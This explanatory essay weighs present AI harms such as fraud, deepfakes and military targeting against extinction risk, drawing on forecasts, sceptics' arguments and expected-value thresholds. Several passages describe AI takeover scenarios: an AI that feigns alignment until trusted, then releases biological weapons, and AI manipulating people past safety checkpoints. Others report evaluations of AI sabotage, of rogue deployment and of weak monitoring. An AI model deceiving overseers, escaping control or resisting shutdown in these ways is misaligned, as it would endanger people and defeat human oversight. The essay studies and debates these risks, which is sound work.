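# Three grounds for putting present AI harms first: low risk, unknowable risk and justice

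## What does it mean to put present AI harms first?

People already do harm with artificial intelligence (AI), using it to commit fraud, fake videos of politicians and direct weapons in war. Some researchers think a more powerful future AI might kill everyone. Many critics of the AI industry hold that present harms should come before the risk of extinction, but they give different reasons and do not all mean the same thing by "before".

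### The dispute of September 2026

The argument intensified on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X his resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years doing research there and at its chief rival, OpenAI. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task. A self-improving one would also design its own successors, perhaps faster than people could follow. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

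Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, then backed Coxon in public. He leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to TechSpot, he rated the risk from current models as low and worried instead about a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems began improving themselves.

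Critics answered within days that people were focusing on the wrong dangers. The science writer Philip Ball listed fraud, sexual images of children, violations of artists' copyright and political deepfakes as the dangers that urgently need laws (*Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, 2026). On the same day, Lennard (2026) pointed to data centers and military AI in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the industry's harms, called the extinction claims overblown in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said the companies were actually engaged in regulatory capture, bending the rules to suit themselves.

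Little in this exchange was new. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023. This time the audience was larger and the politics had shifted.

The earlier round began a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. They cited "profound risks to society and humanity" (quoted in Goudarzi, 2023). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

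Critics had complained that the March letter drew attention away from demonstrable risks, such as propaganda and bias, and towards possible long-term ones. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) had answered that letter by calling the harms of AI "real and present", as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* recalled. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the critics' complaint also applied to the May sentence. Strictly, though, the people who signed in May placed extinction beside two other large dangers and did not rank it against present harms.

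### Which harms and which risks

A present harm is damage that AI systems, or the people and firms using them, are already doing to identifiable people. One example is a pensioner losing her savings to a caller who uses a clone of her grandson's voice. Present harms can also be lethal. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that armed forces increasingly use AI to direct weapons, with minimal human oversight, and that people are dying as a result. Present harms, even lethal ones, differ from extinction because they already have victims and the rest of humanity survives them.

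Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, for instance by releasing engineered diseases. Hubinger's 10% refers only to this risk.

Existential risk includes extinction, but also permanent collapse and permanent loss of human control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board the same week, wrote that if people built a superintelligence without better alignment, he would expect them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" in that case. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him among those who share the fear. If some people survived but could never again overrule the machines, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

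Catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large but survivable disaster. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 100 million people, for example, most of humanity would live and civilization would probably recover. Writers disagree about how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, so an estimate of the probability means little without a stated threshold.

People in the debate switch between these three risks, often within a sentence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, wrote that AI could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given odds on things going "really, really badly", which might cover any of the three. As a result, an estimate of the chance of "doom" may overstate the chance that everyone dies.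 Equally, a critic who shows that some humans would survive almost anything has not shown that a permanent loss of control is unlikely.

Many possible AI harms are neither present harms nor extinction risks. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, thinks that an AI strong enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He worries much more about people using AI to hurt and oppress other people. Some of that is happening now, and some of it is a forecast. Ranking present harms against extinction risk doesn't settle how much priority the forecast harms should get.

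### Four senses of "first"

A legislature might have $100 million to spend on the dangers of AI and time for one AI bill a year. Even if a majority of its members agreed that present harms come first, they could still vote for very different measures.

People who want to put present harms first might mean first in time. A legislature could pass a law against deepfakes this year and take up superintelligence next year. This wouldn't imply that deepfakes matter more, just as a couple can fix a leaking tap before writing their wills without thinking the tap is more important. The delay does no harm if the second task can wait. Someone who shares Hubinger's fears for the coming decade might accept a one-year delay but not an eight-year one.

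Or they might mean a larger share of money and attention, say $70 million for present harms and $30 million for research on preventing extinction. A member who wants a 55% share for present harms and a member who wants 99% can both say that present harms come first. It also matters whether they mean the total budget or the next dollar. Somebody could believe that present harms deserve most of the budget and still want to give the next million to extinction research, because it currently gets too little.

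Third, the priority could be a default, meaning that the legislature spends the money on present harms until better evidence about extinction arrives, and then reconsiders. This puts the burden of proof on those who fear extinction, and the size of that burden depends on what would count as better evidence. For example, legislators might disagree about whether it would be enough for an AI to copy itself to outside computers during a test. A member who cannot name anything that would change the allocation has a permanent ranking in mind rather than a default.

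Lexical priority is far stricter than any of these. The term comes from how dictionaries sort words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. If present harms have lexical priority over extinction risk, even the largest reduction in extinction risk can't make up for the smallest increase in present harm. The legislature would have to spend the whole $100 million on present harms such as fraud and deepfakes as long as another dollar could reduce any of them. Since fraud is unlikely to disappear, in practice the legislature would never spend anything on extinction risk.

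Critics seldom say which sense they mean. Ball's call for urgent legislation on present dangers fits the first and second senses about equally well and doesn't require the fourth. The difference matters because an argument that justifies addressing present harms earlier, or giving them 60% of a budget, may be far too weak to justify lexical priority.

### Credence and expected value

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A cyclist who thinks it unlikely that anyone will steal her bicycle this year might put her credence in a theft at 5%. That number is a credence whether she bases it on local theft figures or on her impression of the street, though the theft figures are stronger evidence.

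Expected value turns such beliefs into something she can use for a decision. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. With a 5% chance of losing $800 and a 95% chance of losing nothing, her expected loss is

0.05 × $800 + 0.95 × $0 = $40.

A lock that made theft impossible would therefore be worth buying at $25 but not at $60, if money is all she cares about. If the $25 lock only lowers the chance of theft from 5% to 3%, it saves her 0.02 × $800, or $16, on average, so she shouldn't buy it. The size of the possible loss and the difference the precaution would make matter as much as the probability of the loss. A precaution can therefore be worth taking against something that probably won't happen, and most people who insure their homes against fire expect never to have one.

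Hubinger's figure of "greater than 10%" is harder to use in a calculation like this, because it sets a minimum but no maximum and he offered it as a personal opinion. Axios explained that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders think instead of an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Both groups are talking about a credence of 10%, but the outsiders assume it rests on the sort of testing and records that aviation has.

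### Three grounds for one conclusion

The conclusion that present harms come first can rest on any of three premises.

- The low-probability ground: AI extinction is improbable.
- The epistemic ground: nobody can estimate the probability of AI extinction well enough to act on it.
- The justice ground: the people who suffer present harms, often already disadvantaged, have a stronger moral claim.

All three grounds appeared in the replies to Coxon or in the older debate behind them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relied on the first, low risk. After Coxon appeared on television with the presenter Anderson Cooper, Marcus (2026) told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they did not need to worry about that scenario. He argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to it killing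 every human, and he had never seen anyone do so carefully.

Ball objects instead to the basis of Hubinger's 10% estimate. He wrote that the number "seems plucked out of thin air" and that nobody in the media had asked how Hubinger arrived at it. This objection does not by itself imply that the true figure is lower.

*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* records a clear statement of the justice ground by Whittaker, a longtime critic of the large technology companies. She said that AI systems already threaten or harm low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argued that waiting for a threat that also includes the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else do not matter until then. Her argument does not rely on any probability, so someone who accepted Hubinger's figure could still find it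 persuasive.

Each ground needs a further step to show that present harms should come first. Someone who argues that the risk is low has to say how much weight to give an unlikely disaster that would kill everyone. Someone who argues that the risk is unknowable needs a rule for acting without a reliable estimate of its probability. An argument from justice has to include how much stronger the claim of people harmed now is, and whether it would outweigh any number of other people's lives.

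### The distraction claim

Much of the criticism in September 2026 instead held that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour responded directly to Coxon and Hubinger, and the article's summary includes the line "This extinction fantasy distracts from the real damage AI is already doing." In May 2023, the linguist Emily Bender had already compared the extinction statement to shouting "Look a monster!" to draw attention away from data theft, energy use and bias. She made a similar point to the BBC three years later, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

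The distraction claim is a causal claim that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms. Testing it would require counting things such as news stories, committee hearings and research grants, and estimating what the numbers would have been without the talk of extinction. These counts could not show that present harms deserve priority. The word "distraction" obscures this because it implies that the attention belonged with present harms. A person who thinks extinction is the more serious problem could accept that Coxon's post pushed stories about deepfakes off the front page and still approve of the change.

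Whether a warning diverts attention is also a separate question from whether it is sincere. Bender's monster was a deliberate trick, but Ball cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's view that existential warnings may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Ball and Seymour accept that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote.

One can put present harms first because extinction from AI is unlikely, and still doubt that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. The technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) comes close to this position. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, he states flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race. Yet he thinks the idea may help fuel the movement against the big technology companies, whose actual conduct he considers bad enough. If he is right, fear of extinction could draw more attention to present harms.

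## How low is the risk of extinction, according to forecasters and sceptics?

Most sceptics are less categorical than Merchant and accept that AI could conceivably kill everyone, but they argue that too many unlikely things would have to happen first. An AI would need power over the physical world, a way to kill people everywhere, and a reason to try.

### Physical limits

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued on physical grounds that the risk of extinction is low. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They assumed for the sake of argument that someone would build a superintelligence, then listed three ways one species can drive another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment it lives in.

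They argued that AI can't do any of these on its own. People mine the metals, build the power plants and chip factories, and lay the cables, so an AI that killed them would cut off its own supplies. It could survive without people only if machines ran that entire chain, and robotics advances far more slowly than software. To kill on a large scale, it would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments would first have to build. And it couldn't wreck the climate by using too much energy unless people kept building data centers for it. They called these steps checkpoints because at each one people would see the danger growing and could intervene.

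An AI might get around the checkpoints by manipulating people into building the plants or firing the weapons. Richards and colleagues raise this objection and answer that society should prepare as it does for phishing, with training and protective software. That answer is weak because phishing defenses are worth having even if they stop only most attacks, but a single successful manipulation of the wrong laboratory or army could cause a disaster.

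A better reply to their argument is that AI may not depend on people forever. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how the dependence might end. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its bleaker ending. In it, a superintelligent AI behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases biological weapons. The story includes all the checkpoints, but people have little reason to stop at them because life keeps getting better.

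The story shows that a checkpoint only helps if people recognize it and are willing to give up something valuable when they reach it, though it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. The physical argument is therefore strong for the next few years, while robots still can't run a mine or a chip factory without people, and weaker for the rest of the century.

### Killing every human

Marcus concedes more than the Noema essay does. He expects superintelligent machines to exist eventually, though he doesn't believe machines are trying to take over now or will do so soon. He doubts that a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. Marcus thinks people who warn of extinction underrate humanity and know almost nothing about how wars work, even though they are in effect predicting one. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate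 Soares, the best attempt to explain how a superintelligence would kill everyone, but he found that part of the book weak.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. A disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, many of them in remote places and on their guard.

*AI 2027* at least addresses this problem. In its ending, drones hunt down the people left in bunkers and submarines. Marcus could reasonably ask how the AI would make and spread its weapons unnoticed, and why nobody would fight back effectively. A common answer is that nobody can foresee the moves of a much cleverer opponent, just as a chess beginner can't say how a grandmaster will beat her but should still expect to lose. Chess players start with equal forces, however, whereas in a war the less clever side may have far more soldiers, fuel and territory.

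Even some people who fear an AI takeover accept part of Marcus's point. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover would have only about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. If he is right, the difficulty of killing everyone greatly reduces the risk of extinction, but much of the existential risk remains because the survivors would still have lost control to AI.

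Marcus's claim is also largely about the near future. The full title of his article ends with "by 2030", and Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon "around timing". He gives much less reason for confidence about 2080.

### Pinker on motive and intelligence

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that an AI would have no reason to attack. The editor's introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his earlier remark that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." In his view, humans seek dominance because natural selection gave some primates that drive, and a machine could be highly intelligent without it. He also rejects the thought experiment in which an AI turns everything, including people,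 into paperclips. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as calling such a system "artificially stupid" and unlike anything an advanced society would build and put in charge. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still described most of the extinction scenarios as preposterous, beginning with the paperclips.

But an AI could be dangerous without wanting dominance, just as a developer who drains a marsh to build a warehouse harms the frogs without having anything against them. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarizes their argument that training would distort whatever values people tried to give the AI, and that keeping humans alive would probably not be the most efficient way for it to get what it ended up wanting.

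This reply assumes that the AI pursues long-term goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this premise but barely defend it. If a company could build a superintelligence that did nothing except answer questions honestly, Pinker's view would look much more plausible. But companies increasingly give their models long tasks to carry out alone, which rewards models that keep working towards a goal.

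Pinker also objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who cowrote *AI 2027*, replied in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He said he needed only the ordinary observation that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still. He pointed out that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, so these abilities seem to rise together. He added that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome their failures at simple arithmetic. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid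 flow.

Alexander is more convincing than Pinker on whether AI will surpass people, but his reply does less to answer Pinker's point about experiments. Even a brilliant machine would probably have to test a new pathogen before relying on it, and tests take time and may attract attention. This is a reason to expect the danger to develop more slowly and visibly, but not to rule it out.

The policy publication Lawfare concluded that Yudkowsky and Soares had left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The sceptics haven't answered these questions either. They give reasons to lower the probability of extinction but don't show by how much, and "extremely unlikely" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion.

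### The forecasts

Several groups have asked for numerical estimates of extinction risk. The earliest exercise discussed below, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. The tournament's results are now mainly of historical interest, and the superforecasters turned out to have underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

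The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on Wave 9, which asked people to imagine two scenarios for 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

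In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models for forecasts as well. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models.

Two other surveys used different questions. The organizers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

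| Source | Date | Sample | Exact outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Noetel, Delphi study | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophic outcome from a particular AI risk, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion lost | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
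| Summit survey | February 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, slow scenario | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Experts | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
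| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, no scenario | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Experts | As above | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 9, rapid scenario | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Experts | As above | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO | 10 September 2026 | Four AI models | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |

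All the figures are medians except those from the Delphi study, which are group judgments about separate risks.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Only the 2022 tournament figures in the table are specifically about human extinction from AI. Much of the spread in the estimates comes from people answering different questions.

The LEAP experts' estimates depend heavily on how severe the outcome is. They gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a 2% chance that it would kill over a tenth of humanity by then, which is about a thirtieth of the first figure.

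The Delphi study set a low threshold for catastrophe, which makes its figures look alarming beside the others. It counted a million deaths as catastrophic, whereas a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Financial losses alone could also meet the threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts saw a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. A very bad year for online fraud could therefore come close to the financial threshold without threatening human survival. The Delphi study is better evidence that present harms may grow very large than that AI will kill everyone.

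The summit survey's 25% covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the question didn't mention AI as the cause. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Even forecasting specialists can blur these outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to AIRO says Amodei gave a 25% chance of human extinction, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly".

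The LEAP figures put a rough ceiling on extinction risk. An AI that killed everyone would also have killed more than 10% of people, so a consistent forecaster can't think extinction is more likely than the wider catastrophe, unless the deaths are spread over more than five years. The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 should therefore be no higher than 5%, and is probably well below that. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. If AI catastrophes were as likely to cause extinction as catastrophes in general, 5% would become 1.5%. This is only an illustration, because AI catastrophes might be more or less likely than others to cause extinction.

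The deadline affects a forecast almost as much as the outcome being forecast. The AIRO median, from the same models forecasting the same event, rises from 0.47% by 2030 to 12.3% by 2100, about 26 times as high. People who put the risk under 1% and people who put it over 10% may therefore just have different years in mind. Forecasts also vary with the assumed speed of progress. The LEAP experts gave 2% by 2100 assuming slow progress and 10% assuming rapid progress.

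Some of the disagreement is real, however. Hubinger puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while the LEAP experts gave only 5% for a much less severe catastrophe by 2050, even with rapid progress. Definitions can't explain this gap, because a narrower outcome and a nearer deadline should make Hubinger's figure lower. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on an identical question about AI extinction. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

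Part of this comes from who answers. People who think AI might destroy humanity are more likely to spend their careers on the problem and to attend a summit about it. Similarly, about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI extinction is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The higher estimates may still be right, since people can also come to take a danger seriously by studying it closely. But the summit's 25% can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

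The wording of a question can matter even more. In a tournament-related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement, expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such numbers, but nobody had tested this.

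The AIRO models disagree as well, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark, which is a good reason to take the models seriously on questions that resolve soon, but a weaker reason to do so on questions about 2100. The models have also learned from what humans have written about AI risk, so they are not an independent check on human opinion.

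### What happened when the two sides talked

If the remaining disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, discussion should have reduced it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes the Institute's full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

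The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. Few people had changed their minds in the tournament the year before either, even though the organizers paid them for persuading others.

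The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would shift their views about 2100. One was whether outside evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to one of their best cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result because it suggests that some sceptics think AI is dangerous but slow. The comparison with the 2100 forecasts isn't exact, since the 1,000-year question also covers outcomes that humanity would survive. Still, sceptics who give 0.12% by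 2100 can hardly be assuming that AI could never do people serious harm.

The disagreement seems to be mainly about causes and predictions, not values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found this pattern in what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and interpreted the adversarial collaboration in the same way. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it is to kill everyone, while the concerned group gave more weight to how unusual it would be to share the world with something more intelligent than people. Two months of discussion gave neither group much new evidence on those points. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) accordingly presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

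### Evidence from current systems

Existing AI systems provide more direct evidence, though about a narrower question. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by that summer. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Hubinger was one of the internal reviewers. His later warning doesn't contradict that judgment, because it was about superintelligence.

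Outside evaluators have begun to study the same question. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls it an assessment of "rogue deployment", roughly the danger that agents start operating outside their developers' control.

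In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence might still support the lower rating. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

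This supports a low estimate for the models of mid-2026 but gives little support to one for the models of 2036. A bank with a broken alarm may be safe for now because the local burglars can't open its vault, but its manager shouldn't expect that to last if the burglars are learning quickly. The AIRO models' forecasts also linked capability to risk. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the following six months than it had forecast, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose, by a factor of 1.42 across the group.

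The sceptics' physical argument doesn't have the same weakness, because it would still apply to a much more intelligent AI that depended on people for electricity and chips. Progress in robotics and automated industry would undermine the argument, but misalignment tests of today's models don't measure that progress.

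## How low would the risk have to be for present harms to come first?

If the sceptics are right and the chance that AI kills everyone this century is only one in a thousand, the expected toll is still 8.2 million deaths, more than most present harms cause. But a legislature can't eliminate the whole risk, so it has to compare how much its next few million dollars would reduce the risk of extinction with how much the same money would reduce the harm from fraud or deepfakes.

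### The threshold

Take two projects that cost the same. The extinction project would lower the risk of extinction, p, by a fraction r, so r = 0.5 would mean halving it. If N people would die in the catastrophe, the project saves p × r × N lives in expectation. The rival project would prevent present harm as bad as B deaths. It does more good if B is larger than p × r × N, which is true whenever p is below

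p* = B / (r × N).

Suppose N is 8.2 billion, roughly everyone alive, r is 1 in 10,000 and B is 1,000. Then r × N is 820,000, and the threshold p* is 1,000 / 820,000, or about 0.12%. If the chance of extinction is 0.5%, the extinction project saves 4,100 expected lives, compared with 1,000 for its rival. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves only about 8.

The 0.12% threshold is only illustrative, because r and B are both made-up numbers. Calling the risk "low" doesn't settle whether present harms should come first until somebody supplies the other figures. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament is about three times this threshold. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12%, which almost exactly matches it, though their estimate was for a somewhat wider catastrophe.

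B is the harm that the rival project would prevent, which is usually much less than all the harm of that kind. If voice-cloning scams did as much harm as 50,000 deaths and a warning campaign prevented 2% of that harm, B would be 1,000. B also depends on how many stolen pensions are as bad as one death, and on whether harm to people who are already badly off counts for more, which is part of the justice ground.

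### What the money can achieve

The fraction r measures tractability, or how much a given effort would change the outcome. It is often the least well-supported number in the calculation. Several groups have surveyed forecasters about p, but estimating r requires judging how far a particular grant would reduce a danger that nobody has yet seen, and how much of the work other people would have done anyway. Even the sign of r is uncertain. Safety research can make AI models easier to control and therefore more profitable, which may speed up the race to build a superintelligence. If that effect is large enough, r is negative and the project is not worth funding, however high p is.

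With N and B as before, the threshold depends on r as follows:

| r | Threshold p* |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0012% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1 million | 12% |
| 1 in 10 million | None |

In the last row, even certain extinction wouldn't justify the extinction project, because it would save only 820 expected lives.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill guessed at r in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They supposed that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk by at least 1%, and conservatively put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the next century. Counting only people alive today, the money would save an expected 82,000 lives. They also estimated that GiveWell's top charities, which work on problems such as malaria, save 0.025 lives per $100, as *A case against strong longtermism* notes. At that rate, $1 billion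 would save 250,000 lives. The threshold is therefore about 0.3%, and at a risk of 0.1% the health charities would save more lives.

Malaria isn't an AI harm, and the charities might not be able to spend an extra billion dollars as effectively. But the example shows that reducing existential risk and addressing present harms can be close in effectiveness when only present people count. The forecaster Eli Lifland similarly argues that, without counting future generations, reducing existential risk is not much more effective than the best near-term work.

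Tractability also falls as spending grows. The first $10 million might pay for the most promising extinction research, at an r of 1 in 10,000, and the next $10 million for weaker proposals at 1 in 100,000. With B still at 1,000, the threshold rises from 0.12% to 1.2%. A legislator who puts p at 0.5% should then fund the first batch of research and spend the next $10 million on present harms. This supports splitting the budget rather than giving either side lexical priority.

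### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future lives. If those lives count, N is far larger than 8.2 billion. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10^16, or ten million billion, as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected number of future lives. With r and B unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.12% to one in a billion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction from AI would be a thousand times above that threshold.

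This arithmetic is central to strong longtermism, roughly the view that the far future matters most in today's biggest decisions. One objection is that preventing a happy life from ever starting is not a loss comparable to a death. The philosopher David Thorstad instead grants longtermists their ethics and disputes their calculations.

### Thorstad's objections

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, the expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand.

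Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × q. Survival secures the value of this century and gives humanity a chance at the later ones, which together are worth v / q. The value of the project is therefore

f × q × v / q = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less of a future to protect, and these two effects cancel out. Thorstad concludes that people who think humanity is in great danger in every century can't also claim that reducing the danger now has astronomical value.

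An AI project removes only part of the total risk. In Thorstad's model it is worth r × p × v / q, so N in the threshold formula becomes the number of lives in a century divided by q. A steady population of 8.2 billion people who live for 80 years makes about 10 billion lives a century. With r at 1 in 10,000 and B at 1,000, the thresholds are:

| Lives that count | N | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|
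| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 0.12% |
| Future people too, with a 20% extinction risk every century | 51 billion | 0.02% |
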